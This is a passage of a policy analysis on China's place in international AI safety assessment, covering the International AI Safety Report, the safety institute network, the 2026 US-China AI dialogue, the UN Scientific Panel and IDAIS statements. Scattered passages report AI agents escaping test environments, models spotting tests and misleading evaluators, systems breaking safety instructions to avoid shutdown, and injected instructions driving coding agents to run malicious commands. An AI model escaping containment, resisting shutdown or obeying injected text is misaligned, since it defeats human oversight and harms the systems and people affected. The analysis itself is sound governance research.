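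| Weapons | Advanced AI could be misused for weapons of mass destruction (head of CAICT, 2025) | AI can give some help with known biological and chemical weapons, but making them still takes substantial resources and expertise |

The Report and the Framework agree on which risks exist. Their assessments of how serious those risks are are harder to compare, because the Report sets out a range of expert opinion on loss of control, while the Framework, as far as press accounts show, only leaves it open as a possibility. They also describe the danger differently. The Report covers abilities that researchers can test, such as programming, hacking and evading human oversight. The Framework includes self-awareness, which does not appear in the Report's Chinese summary.

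### Where the agreement could have come from

The Report may have influenced Chinese thinking, both may have drawn on the same research, Chinese scientists may have made the point earlier in China, or more than one of these may be true.

The report came out early enough to have influenced the Framework. The interim edition was published four months before the first Framework, and the full edition eight months before the revision. The strongest hint of influence is the leap in intelligence that the regulator added in 2025. In January of that year, the full report had warned that governments that wait for strong evidence could be caught unprepared by a sudden, sharp rise in AI capabilities.

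However, the regulator's drafters could have taken the idea from a Chinese source instead. In July 2025 Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, told the World AI Conference that AI that controlled its own training would develop faster and could exceed humans' ability to predict and control it. Concordia AI noted that Zheng had briefed the Politburo on AI that April. His remarks to the Politburo about loss of control are not public, but he has more direct access to the leadership than any known reader of the Report.

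The idea is also much older in China. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay based largely on Chinese-language sources, traces it to a 2015 article by Huang Tiejun, who later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Huang thought machines might surpass the human brain and then improve themselves, and he wasn't sure whether people would meet "angels or devils". In 2021 he and six co-authors listed three sources of risk from AGI: models people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and consciousness people cannot control. Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI while its intelligence was still rudimentary. He has also warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness".

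This makes the debate within China the more likely source of the Framework's reference to self-awareness, but that is far from certain, and the reference could also have come from science fiction. The Framework may also differ less from the Report than it appears to. Logogram suggests that Zhang probably means a combination of long-term goals, strategic planning and an AI system's knowledge of its own situation, which researchers elsewhere discuss under other names.

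Chinese diplomats had also raised the subject before Bletchley. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that the world must prevent risks beyond human control and keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". That same month, Zeng told the Council that AI could cause human extinction. Both statements appear in MIRI's memo. They rule out the simplest version of the first explanation, that Beijing learned of the danger from the Report.

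But researchers who use the same methods on similar models can be expected to reach similar conclusions, whether or not they read the Report. Logogram points out that Huang's three categories roughly match earlier Western ones. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should improve at the same rate. He presented this "45-degree law" soon after METR, an American group that tests AI models, published a similar graph. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, reports that his laboratory has also used testing software from the UK AI Security Institute, where part of the Report's secretariat works.

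Incidents are another shared source. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for vigilance about advanced models that get out of test environments and attack real systems. OpenAI agents had done this in July, when they broke into the model platform Hugging Face. CNA reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the barriers of a British test environment in August. These incidents gave Wang enough reason to take the problem seriously without a scientific assessment.

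Different evidence would support each explanation:

- **Influence of the Report:** references in the Framework's drafts, categories or figures that first appeared in the Report, or an account by someone who took part in the drafting. The Fudan study contains a traceable item of this kind, the 30-minute figure for agents.
- **Shared research:** lists of references in which the Framework's drafters and the Report's writers cite the same experiments but not each other.
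- **Earlier debate at home:** the same wording in Chinese texts from before May 2024, and a known link between their authors and the drafters.

Judging by public information, shared research and China's domestic debate explain most of the agreement. The Report may have affected details, especially in the 2025 revision, but it is unlikely to be why Chinese regulators worry about loss of control.

### How seriously Beijing takes the danger

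In its memo, MIRI takes the hopeful view that China wants to coordinate with other countries on AI and has signalled this for years. Besides Xi's speech, it quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that everyone ignores. That July, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework for AI governance to be set up as soon as possible. The scientists it quotes were blunter. Andrew Yao said in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people, and Zeng said in April 2026 that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough.

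MIRI chose the statements in its memo to encourage its readers, and someone with the opposite aim could compile a gloomier list. Several of the speakers were addressing foreigners, at the UN, in Davos or on a panel with an American senator. Zeng and Yao are quoted in the memo, contribute to the Report and help to lead CnAISDA, so these are not three independent signs of Chinese concern.

Most of the statements Logogram collected are in Chinese, and many come from speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and never promoted abroad, so they are unlikely to be a show for foreigners. Scientists in China can speak quite freely about their field while the leadership has not settled its position. The essay contrasts these statements with the testimony of Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst, who told Congress in 2025 that he suspected there was no parallel conversation about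 the risks in China. He was wrong, and his mistake shows how little of the Chinese debate reaches Washington.

The sceptics mostly accept that the scientists are sincere but doubt that they have much influence. A commentary in AI Frontiers, published after the July 2025 conference, describes frontier safety as a lower priority for China than development and economic growth. It found that CnAISDA, despite its eminent leaders, had done little of substance about global-scale risks. None of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, although compliance was patchy elsewhere too. Part of this assessment now looks dated, because the agent guidelines and the work on a mandatory standard, which both go beyond talk, came later.

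In September 2026 CNA reported that Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as a powerful technology whose risks they can contain with technical standards, regulation and state oversight. At the time, leading American developers were calling for a slower pace of AI development. China Daily called their proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and a foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering". The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. His concern was about a rival's technology harming China rather than people everywhere losing control of AI.

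Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told reporters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. That is plausible for the experts, but Beijing and the Report also seem to differ on how well anyone can control the technology. The Framework does not contradict the official confidence, because a government can believe both that loss of control is possible and that good rules will prevent it. But Bengio and colleagues found that no existing method reliably prevents even plainly unsafe outputs, and that developers understand little about how their own models work. An official who accepted those findings would have reason to be less confident in standards and oversight.

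A good test of Beijing's priorities is whether it would hold back a useful product because the safeguards were not ready. It has done something similar once, in 2023, when, according to CNA, Chinese companies delayed their chatbot launches for months while the regulator finished its rules for generative AI. So the government can make companies wait, but it has not yet shown that it would do so over the risk of losing control of AI, and since early 2026 it has been pressing for AI in every industry.

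## What membership of the safety institute network would add

China takes part in the Report but not in the institute network, through which government bodies compare how they test AI models. The Report reviews public research, while the network's members do some of the testing themselves and can share unpublished information with each other. Membership would therefore give China knowledge that a seat on the Panel cannot, though probably less than outsiders assume, because governments do the most sensitive testing alone or with one close ally.

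### The network and its work

AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that study the risks of AI and, in some countries, test advanced models. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Almost the same group of governments had agreed on testing at Bletchley, but the network adds Kenya and does not include Germany and Italy as separate members.

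The network's mission statement covers research, testing, common guidance on how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at different levels of development. Members planned to run joint exercises and to share results from their national tests "where appropriate", wording that does not require them to share any.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The US remained a member of the network, but two months later it was not on the Report's Panel. Since then, apparently, China has been on the Panel but not in the network, so neither body has included both governments.

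The joint exercises have been modest. For the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on general knowledge, languages and its tendency to invent answers. A second exercise, in early 2025, tested two other downloadable models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, but no Chinese institute took part. A third, in mid-2025, tested AI agents in areas including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The members mainly wanted to learn how a test's design affects its results. A Chinese laboratory could have joined the first two exercises without seeing any company's secrets.

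Testing before release happens outside the network. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, under an agreement between the two countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

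In June 2026 President Trump signed an order letting developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to their models before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the Treasury leads this work with two security bodies, the National Security Agency and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA. CAISI's parent body is only consulted, and it is unclear whether the new access will feed into CAISI's tests. If an intelligence agency leads the work, it may classify the results, so even Japan or Canada might not see them.

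### Why China is not a member

No member appears to have publicly explained why China is outside the network, and there is no known Chinese application or refusal. The circumstances suggest several reasons.

China had no institute to send when the safety institute network launched in November 2024. CnAISDA was founded three months later, so this can explain China's absence at the launch but not in the two years since. The network's origins probably matter more. It grew out of the testing group at Bletchley, which wanted to work with governments that had "aligned interests", and few officials in Washington would have described China that way.

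Beijing also prefers to work through the United Nations. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked in September 2026 whether talks with Washington were a sufficient framework for governing AI, and said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But CnAISDA's founding document calls for combining work through the UN with coordination among safety institutes worldwide, AI Frontiers reports, so a Chinese objection in principle to such networks is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

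The security case against including Chinese state bodies is serious. Detailed results on hacking or biology could help an attacker, as could the techniques testers use to bring out a model's hidden abilities. In their study of CnAISDA, Singer and colleagues found that one member, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), sits under the industry ministry and has an arm that works in the military industry. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), has been on the American Entity List since March 2025. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers expects it to deter people because its limits are unclear. China's intelligence law also requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese laboratory might be unable to keep confidential information from its own government. Western institutes have ties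 to security agencies too, but a network member has more reason to fear a leak to a rival than to an ally.

The case for excluding Chinese testers is strongest for tests of unreleased models and dangerous capabilities, and much weaker for tests of how well a downloadable model answers questions in Mandarin. The network's members could, in principle, invite Chinese testers only to the second kind, although they would then have to manage two classes of participant.

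Chinese institutions are also looking for their own partners. At a UN-affiliated summit in Geneva in July 2026, the state-affiliated think tank CAICT launched an initiative that invites organisations worldwide to pool their capacity for testing models. That month, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and wants to host in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues see an ambition to build alternative institutions. If that leads to separate test methods, Chinese and Western officials will find it harder to compare each other's evidence, even on risks that worry both.

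### CnAISDA as a partner

CnAISDA launched in February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The June 2025 date sometimes given seems to come from the study by Singer and colleagues, published on 16 June. In Chinese the organisation calls itself a network, not an association, and "network" is the better description because it is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and CCID. Its address and phone number are at Tsinghua.

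CnAISDA's best-known figures are well connected. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, has been its main public spokesperson. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Andrew Yao, a senior adviser to the Report, gives the group scientific standing, and Yi Zeng, China's nominee, is also among its leaders. A foreign institute that approached CnAISDA would therefore meet some of the same people who already comment on the Report. But it could gain contact with the staff who run tests at the member institutions.

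CnAISDA does not test models itself. Singer and colleagues conclude that it mainly represents China abroad and also advises the government. When AI Frontiers examined it in 2025, it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Its relationship with the government was ambiguous, though an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had confirmed that the government backed it. Many observers had expected something stronger after the Communist Party called in 2024 for a "supervision system" for AI safety.

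An institute that wants to share a confidential result needs to know who will receive it, who else will see it and whether anyone can act on it. CnAISDA has no obvious answer to any of these questions.

Canada and France organised their institutes in a similar way and both belong to the network, so CnAISDA's coalition form is not an obstacle. Some of its members can also do the testing. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, together with an analysis of Chinese and foreign models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the risks and methods in it as a sign of convergence with British and American testing. Singer and colleagues are more cautious about Chinese evaluations in general, because the quality and nature of these evaluations are sometimes unclear. Joint testing would be a good way to clarify both, and Shanghai AI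 Laboratory would probably be a better first partner than CnAISDA as a whole.

### What each kind of participation provides

The table compares a government institute in the network with a nominee on the Report's Panel.

| | Member of the network | Nominee on the Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | None by right. Members use models that are open to all or that developers give them under separate agreements | None |
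| Unpublished test results | Possible, if another member decides to share them | None, apart from an early view of the Report's drafts |
| Agreed test methods | Helps to develop them and tries them out | Can comment on how the Report describes them |
| Staff contact | Testers work together on exercises | Meetings with the chair and other nominees, and written comments |
| Speed | Days to months, depending on who shares what | Usually months, and over a year between the last two full editions |
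| Reading of published research | Limited, and mostly about testing | A broad review by around 100 experts |

Membership would probably make the biggest difference to everyday work in test methods. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of its attempts. A laboratory that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10%. If another laboratory allows ten attempts and counts any success, it will report about 65%, because the chance of ten independent failures is 0.9^10, or roughly 35%. An official who saw only the two figures might conclude that the laboratories disagreed about the danger, but testers who work side by side quickly notice that their methods differ.

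Shanghai AI Laboratory has used the British institute's Inspect software without belonging to the network, so non-members can learn some methods. But testers using the software still have to decide how many attempts to allow, which tools to give the model and what score should cause alarm. They make many of these decisions in conversation, and their reasons may never appear in a paper.

The Report compares the findings of many studies, which the network does not attempt on the same scale. This comparison is needed because a test can show that a model gives correct instructions for a step in making a pathogen, but not how many people could carry out the other steps, whether they could get the same help from a textbook, or how much harm would follow. Some 30 governments nominate people to comment on the Report, and many of these governments have no means of testing a frontier model.

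The Report is more useful for agreeing on which risks exist and setting out where experts disagree, while the network is more useful for checking the evidence about a particular model. Access to the Report does not make up for the missing tests, and a Chinese institute with good tests would still need something like the Report to interpret the results.

### A dangerous capability in a government test

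Suppose an American developer gives the US government a new model three weeks before its planned release. The testers find that it can break into a type of control system used in power stations, which no earlier model could do.

On that day the developer and a few American agencies know about the result. British testers may also know, if they are examining the same model. The American government then decides whether to tell anyone else. It might warn the other members of the network within days so they can protect their power stations. An institute in Singapore or Tokyo could then ask how the testers got the result and prepare to repeat the test once it had access to the model. The Americans might also say nothing, because a warning would reveal an unrepaired weakness. A member may therefore hear weeks before the public, or at the same time.

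As a nominee, Zeng would hear nothing at this stage. Bengio might not know either, and his writers could not use a secret result. If the developer described the finding at release, Zeng and the public could read it that day. If the government classified it and the developer left it out, the finding might never appear in the Report.

Once a finding was published, how soon it appeared in the Report would depend on the Report's calendar. A finding published a week after the writing period for the January 2025 edition ended would have missed the main text and could have waited ten months for the first Key Update, or almost fourteen for the next full edition. The chair can add a late note, but this is not a full review. Bengio added one to that edition about early test results for o3, then a new OpenAI model. Zeng would eventually get context, such as whether other models had the same ability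 and whether outside researchers found the test convincing. He would see this in draft, before officials who had to wait for publication.

A biological finding would follow much the same path, but with more secrecy, because the details of a dangerous pathogen remain dangerous, whereas operators can discuss a software flaw openly once they have repaired it.

If a Chinese developer lets anyone download its model, members of the network can test it from the day of release without asking Beijing. The British test in August 2026, in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the barriers, did not require China to be in the network. But if CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory found a dangerous ability before a model's release, the members would have no agreed way to hear of it. China's exclusion therefore also puts the members at a disadvantage, which will grow if Chinese developers start to keep their best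 models closed.

### The US-China dialogue of 2026

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a direct dialogue on AI between their governments. These would be the first such talks since May 2024, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina. But Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier efforts had turned into an exchange of grievances or failed over unrelated issues.

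Contacts resumed before the formal talks. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios met Yin Hejun, China's science and technology minister, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries also signed principles for emerging technologies (Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*). Zeng advises Yin's ministry.

China's commerce ministry said that the first session of the AI dialogue took place in the US in September, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on a channel through which each side could alert the other to serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called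 the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would resume by November. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In Xinhua's report three days later, Guo still called it a dialogue on AI.

It is not confirmed that the November session of the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi held a separate summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Five days later, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next session of the dialogue as due in November, in a caption to Gilad Abiri's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Only the Taiwanese news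 site UDN gave a date, the 27th, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). No account of a session on that day has been found, but it may still have taken place.

The planned agenda overlaps with the network's work. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). His department co-leads the American government's early access to models, so he is better placed than most finance ministers to discuss testing. If this exchange happens, China will get from Washington some of what it misses by being outside the network.

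As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel might not be used in the power station example, because a worrying test result is not clearly an "incident". A model that escaped from its test environment and attacked a Chinese company would be a much clearer case.

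In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what China and the US still had to settle. A person involved on the Chinese side had told the account that time was short in September and that the specific problems would have to wait for November. The account expected the negotiators to discuss which events each side must report, how fast, and what should happen if one side failed to report. They would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, because they could not coordinate otherwise.

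That agenda item suggests that the two governments still had no common definition to work from in late 2026, after three editions of the Report, each with comments from a Chinese nominee. The Report's descriptions of the abilities a system would need to escape control could give them a starting point, but they would have to choose the thresholds themselves.

The political route is also fragile. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. The summit produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement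 from the talks included this. He also spoke in the interview of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

The claim that scientists must build a joint understanding because political routes are closed is less convincing now than it was in 2025. The two leaders met three times in a year and agreed on an alert channel, so they can discuss AI risk without the Report. But their talks go through trade negotiators and depend heavily on both leaders' willingness to keep meeting. So far there is no public sign that the talks give Chinese testers access to an unreleased American model or a confidential test result.

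## Other scientific assessments with Chinese members

Chinese and foreign scientists also describe AI risk together outside the Report, on a UN panel, at private meetings that end in signed statements, and in a report series led from Beijing. Several people take part in more than one of these, so agreement among four documents does not necessarily reflect four independent opinions.

### How the UN chose its panel

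The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) consists of 40 experts who review research on AI for the UN's member states. The idea came from an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres launched in 2023, whose members included Zeng. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, and Guterres opened a call for candidates that October, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations. On 4 February 2026 he proposed 40 people, and the Assembly appointed all of them for three years from 12 February.

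Guterres chose from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Governments may still have had some influence on the list. Ukraine worried about a conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, so at least one government seems to have nominated a candidate. It is not known whether Beijing proposed either of the Chinese members.

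The United States asked for a recorded vote and voted against the appointments, calling the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Only Paraguay also voted against them. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, 117 countries voted in favour, and the other 72 UN members did not vote. Digital Watch does not list the countries in favour, but China was very probably one of them, because it was not among the four that opposed or abstained and it spoke about what the panel should do next.

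China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". This means helping countries, mostly poorer ones, that lack the skills, computing power and institutions to develop and govern AI. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, similarly called for their fair inclusion.

The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Chinese members are Song Haitao, president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute, and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs Zhejiang Lab. The American members are Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota, who applies AI to scientific discovery, and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado Boulder, who specializes in language. None of these four members' biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page mentions AI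 safety. Six members from other countries, including Ressa, also hold posts at American universities, but no member from another country works in mainland China.

Neither Song nor Wang contributes to the Report, which means the UN Scientific Panel includes two Chinese experts from outside the small group around Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Zeng.

### Loss of control and misuse in the UN report

The panel published its first results on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A fuller report will follow in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

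The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that the risk of losing control grows significantly as AI agents gain more freedom to act. The panel judges that current oversight cannot manage this risk adequately, partly because some models can tell when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test and can mislead people could behave well until the test ends, so a good result would not prove that it is safe. The panel cites laboratory experiments in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid shutdown, and concludes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions.

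They also described a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress. Faster progress could produce systems that outsmart people before anyone has a reliable way to control them. This argument is based on forecasts, so it is less well supported than the claim about missing guarantees, which is based on experiments.

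The members warned that advanced AI may let people with little expertise commit fraud, attack computer systems, spread disinformation or misuse biotechnology. Attackers can also target AI agents. In one set of tests, instructions hidden in documents and code caused AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

The members also found that a company that keeps its model closed has the best means of preventing misuse, though these are still insufficient, while a company that publishes the weights has almost none. This finding is uncomfortable for China, whose developers publish many of the leading open-weight models. They did not recommend against publishing, and noted that open-weight models let a country keep sensitive data at home and that no foreign supplier can withdraw them.

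Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes that the panel's members found too little evidence on some subjects, including chemical and biological misuse, and that military AI is outside their mandate.

All 40 panel members are authors, whereas a nominee to the Report only comments on other people's drafts, so Song and Wang are more closely tied to the UN text than Zeng is to the Report. But the text represents a "broad consensus", and the panel does not expect any member to endorse every point. Its summary clearly warns about loss of control. Song and Wang's authorship is some evidence that they accept this warning, though neither has to defend the sentence that states it.

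China's request about capacity-building fits well with what the members argued. They said the divide between countries is about the capacity to influence AI as well as access to it, and noted that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on governance. Many developing countries wanted the same thing as China, so the similarity does not prove that China influenced the members.

Chinese readers could find the warning in state media. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio as saying science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Commentators at Fudan University mentioned loss of control as one problem with agents but wrote far more about the needs of developing countries. They also noted that the panel's donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network,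 an American foundation, and hoped the funding would bring shared ownership and not only the donors' agendas.

Li (2026) reported in *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* that the Chinese law scholar Zhang Linghan expected the panel to help activate a coordinated response in a global AI crisis. That role goes beyond the panel's described mandate, which is to assess evidence.

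### The statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Russell founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of private meetings of scientists and governance experts. The organisers invite the participants, who draft a consensus statement and sign it as individuals. There have been five meetings so far.

| Meeting | Main subject | Main demand |
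|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Unacceptable risks from advanced AI | Registration of powerful models, and immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic and existential risks | A ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, or enable weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
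| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good | International agreements and institutions to prepare for emergencies, backed by safety guarantees and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI systems | Red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | A commitment by states, the US and China above all, to prevent both together |

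Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Zeng all signed the first three statements, according to IDAIS. Yao also took part in the Shanghai meeting. Tsinghua University lists Bengio, Yao and Zhang as participants in the London meeting, where the fifth statement was signed. Zeng's name does not appear in the accounts of these two later meetings.

The first statement gives the most detail about funding. Its signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the full text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The London statement is the most urgent. Its signatories expected groups with very few resources to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a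 year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger tests before release and, where necessary, a delay, under a legal compact rather than voluntary promises. They also called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, to prevent attackers from simply buying the parts of a pathogen.

The English and Chinese versions of the statements do not always match. In the English version of the 2023 statement, the signatories believe that AI "may pose" an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese version has 将, "will". The London statement ends in English with trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, but in Chinese with hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These discrepancies are probably translation slips, and they affect how serious the danger sounds but do not change any of the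 demands.

Developers have also signed, including Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, in Beijing and Sam Bowman of Anthropic in Venice. The scientists also took their texts to officials. After the Beijing meeting they presented the proposed red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" according to IDAIS, and in Shanghai they again met senior officials and company executives. The organisers had every reason to describe the reaction warmly, and officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything. Even so, no one has documented the Report reaching Chinese officials as directly as these texts on loss of control did.

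### Why a statement can demand a red line

Setting a red line requires both facts and a decision about what to forbid. If a model can copy itself to another computer without permission, researchers can measure how often it succeeds, which safeguards stop it and how quickly the ability is growing, and an assessment can report all of this. But measurements alone cannot settle whether a government should forbid such models, because that also depends on how much risk people will accept, what useful research a ban would stop and who would enforce it.

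The Report's mandate covers only factual questions, which also makes it easier for governments to participate. If the Report recommended a ban, a nominee who works in a ministry would be commenting on a policy that their government might oppose, and some governments would probably withdraw their nominees. An IDAIS statement, by contrast, commits only its signatories.

The International AI Safety Report has to explain where experts disagree and why, whereas someone who objects to a statement can decline to sign it, leaving the text as strong as before. A unanimous statement is therefore good evidence of what its signatories think, but poor evidence of what the whole field thinks. The Beijing statement, for example, is better evidence of Yao's opinion of self-copying AI than his place on the Report's list of advisers.

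The boundary is not perfectly clear in practice. The UN Scientific Panel may not prescribe policy either, yet its members wrote that agentic AI "demands action" and that society should make sure it does not build systems that could cause catastrophic harm. This sounds like a red line, but they did not specify which abilities would count, who would check or what would happen to an offender, so a government could agree with the sentence without changing anything.

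### A frontier safety report led from Beijing

The World Internet Conference is a Chinese-led organisation whose AI committee runs a programme on safety and governance. In November 2026 it published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, with Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as co-leads. The publication lists Zeng under Renmin University of China and his Beijing safety institute, not the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so he may have changed employers.

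This is not an equal partnership. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the co-lead at Cambridge, is not in the writing group, whose 11 members all work at institutions in China. The wider list of contributors is more varied. It includes Zhang, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, staff of the European non-profit SaferAI, and people at Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, but no American university or developer of frontier models. The Report has the opposite gap, since no mainland Chinese company reviewed its 2026 edition.

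The writers sort the risks into five areas: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, social effects such as those on jobs and education, and catastrophic and existential risks. They consider the first three the most pressing because these already cause a good deal of harm. They found that evidence on the fifth comes mainly from tests and expert judgment, and that what could trigger a catastrophe is not yet well understood.

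The conference's report nevertheless takes the catastrophic risks seriously. It says that humanity lacks "rigorous scientific guarantees" that artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that matches or exceeds the best human performance across important fields, would stay under control, and that a failure could be catastrophic or even existential. It recommends caution in research, development and use until such AI is shown to be safe and controllable. The International AI Safety Report could not have included this kind of policy advice, but the advice is much softer than the ban in the Beijing statement, which Zeng had signed in 2024. One likely reason is that companies and state-linked bodies contributed to the conference's report, while a consensus statement needs agreement only from the individuals who sign it.

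In their 2026 report, the writers counted about 2,700 media reports of AI incidents and hazards in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025, using a monitor run by the OECD. In an earlier report for the same conference, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used the same monitor's data and counted over 7,900 incidents for 2024. The higher figure may be a running total, or the monitor may have changed its methods. The 2026 writers warn that more records do not necessarily mean more incidents, and the differing counts for 2024 show why.

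The earlier report was also more political. Zeng and colleagues proposed a global system centred on the UN, used the official Chinese slogan of a "community with a shared future for humankind" and criticised export controls as zero-sum thinking. The executive summary of the 2026 report leaves all of this out and concentrates on comparable tests, incident reporting and joint responses, which sceptical foreign readers will find easier to accept. The 2026 report also assesses how well prepared 24 countries are, and finds that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

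### Two findings beside the Report's

On biological misuse, the conference's writers cited the London statement for an "international expert consensus" that AI is reducing the expertise an attacker needs. Bengio and colleagues were more careful in the 2026 edition of the Report. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, they found substantial uncertainty about how much AI's abilities add to the real-world risk of biological weapons, because of the practical obstacles to making them.

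The two findings are compatible, since an attacker could need less expertise and still fail in the laboratory, but they give different impressions of the danger. The Report's wording fits the published evidence better. Even the London signatories claimed only that, by mid-2025, AI could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work, which is far less than producing a finished weapon. A signed statement is also a weak source for a factual claim, because its signatories wrote it to persuade governments to act.

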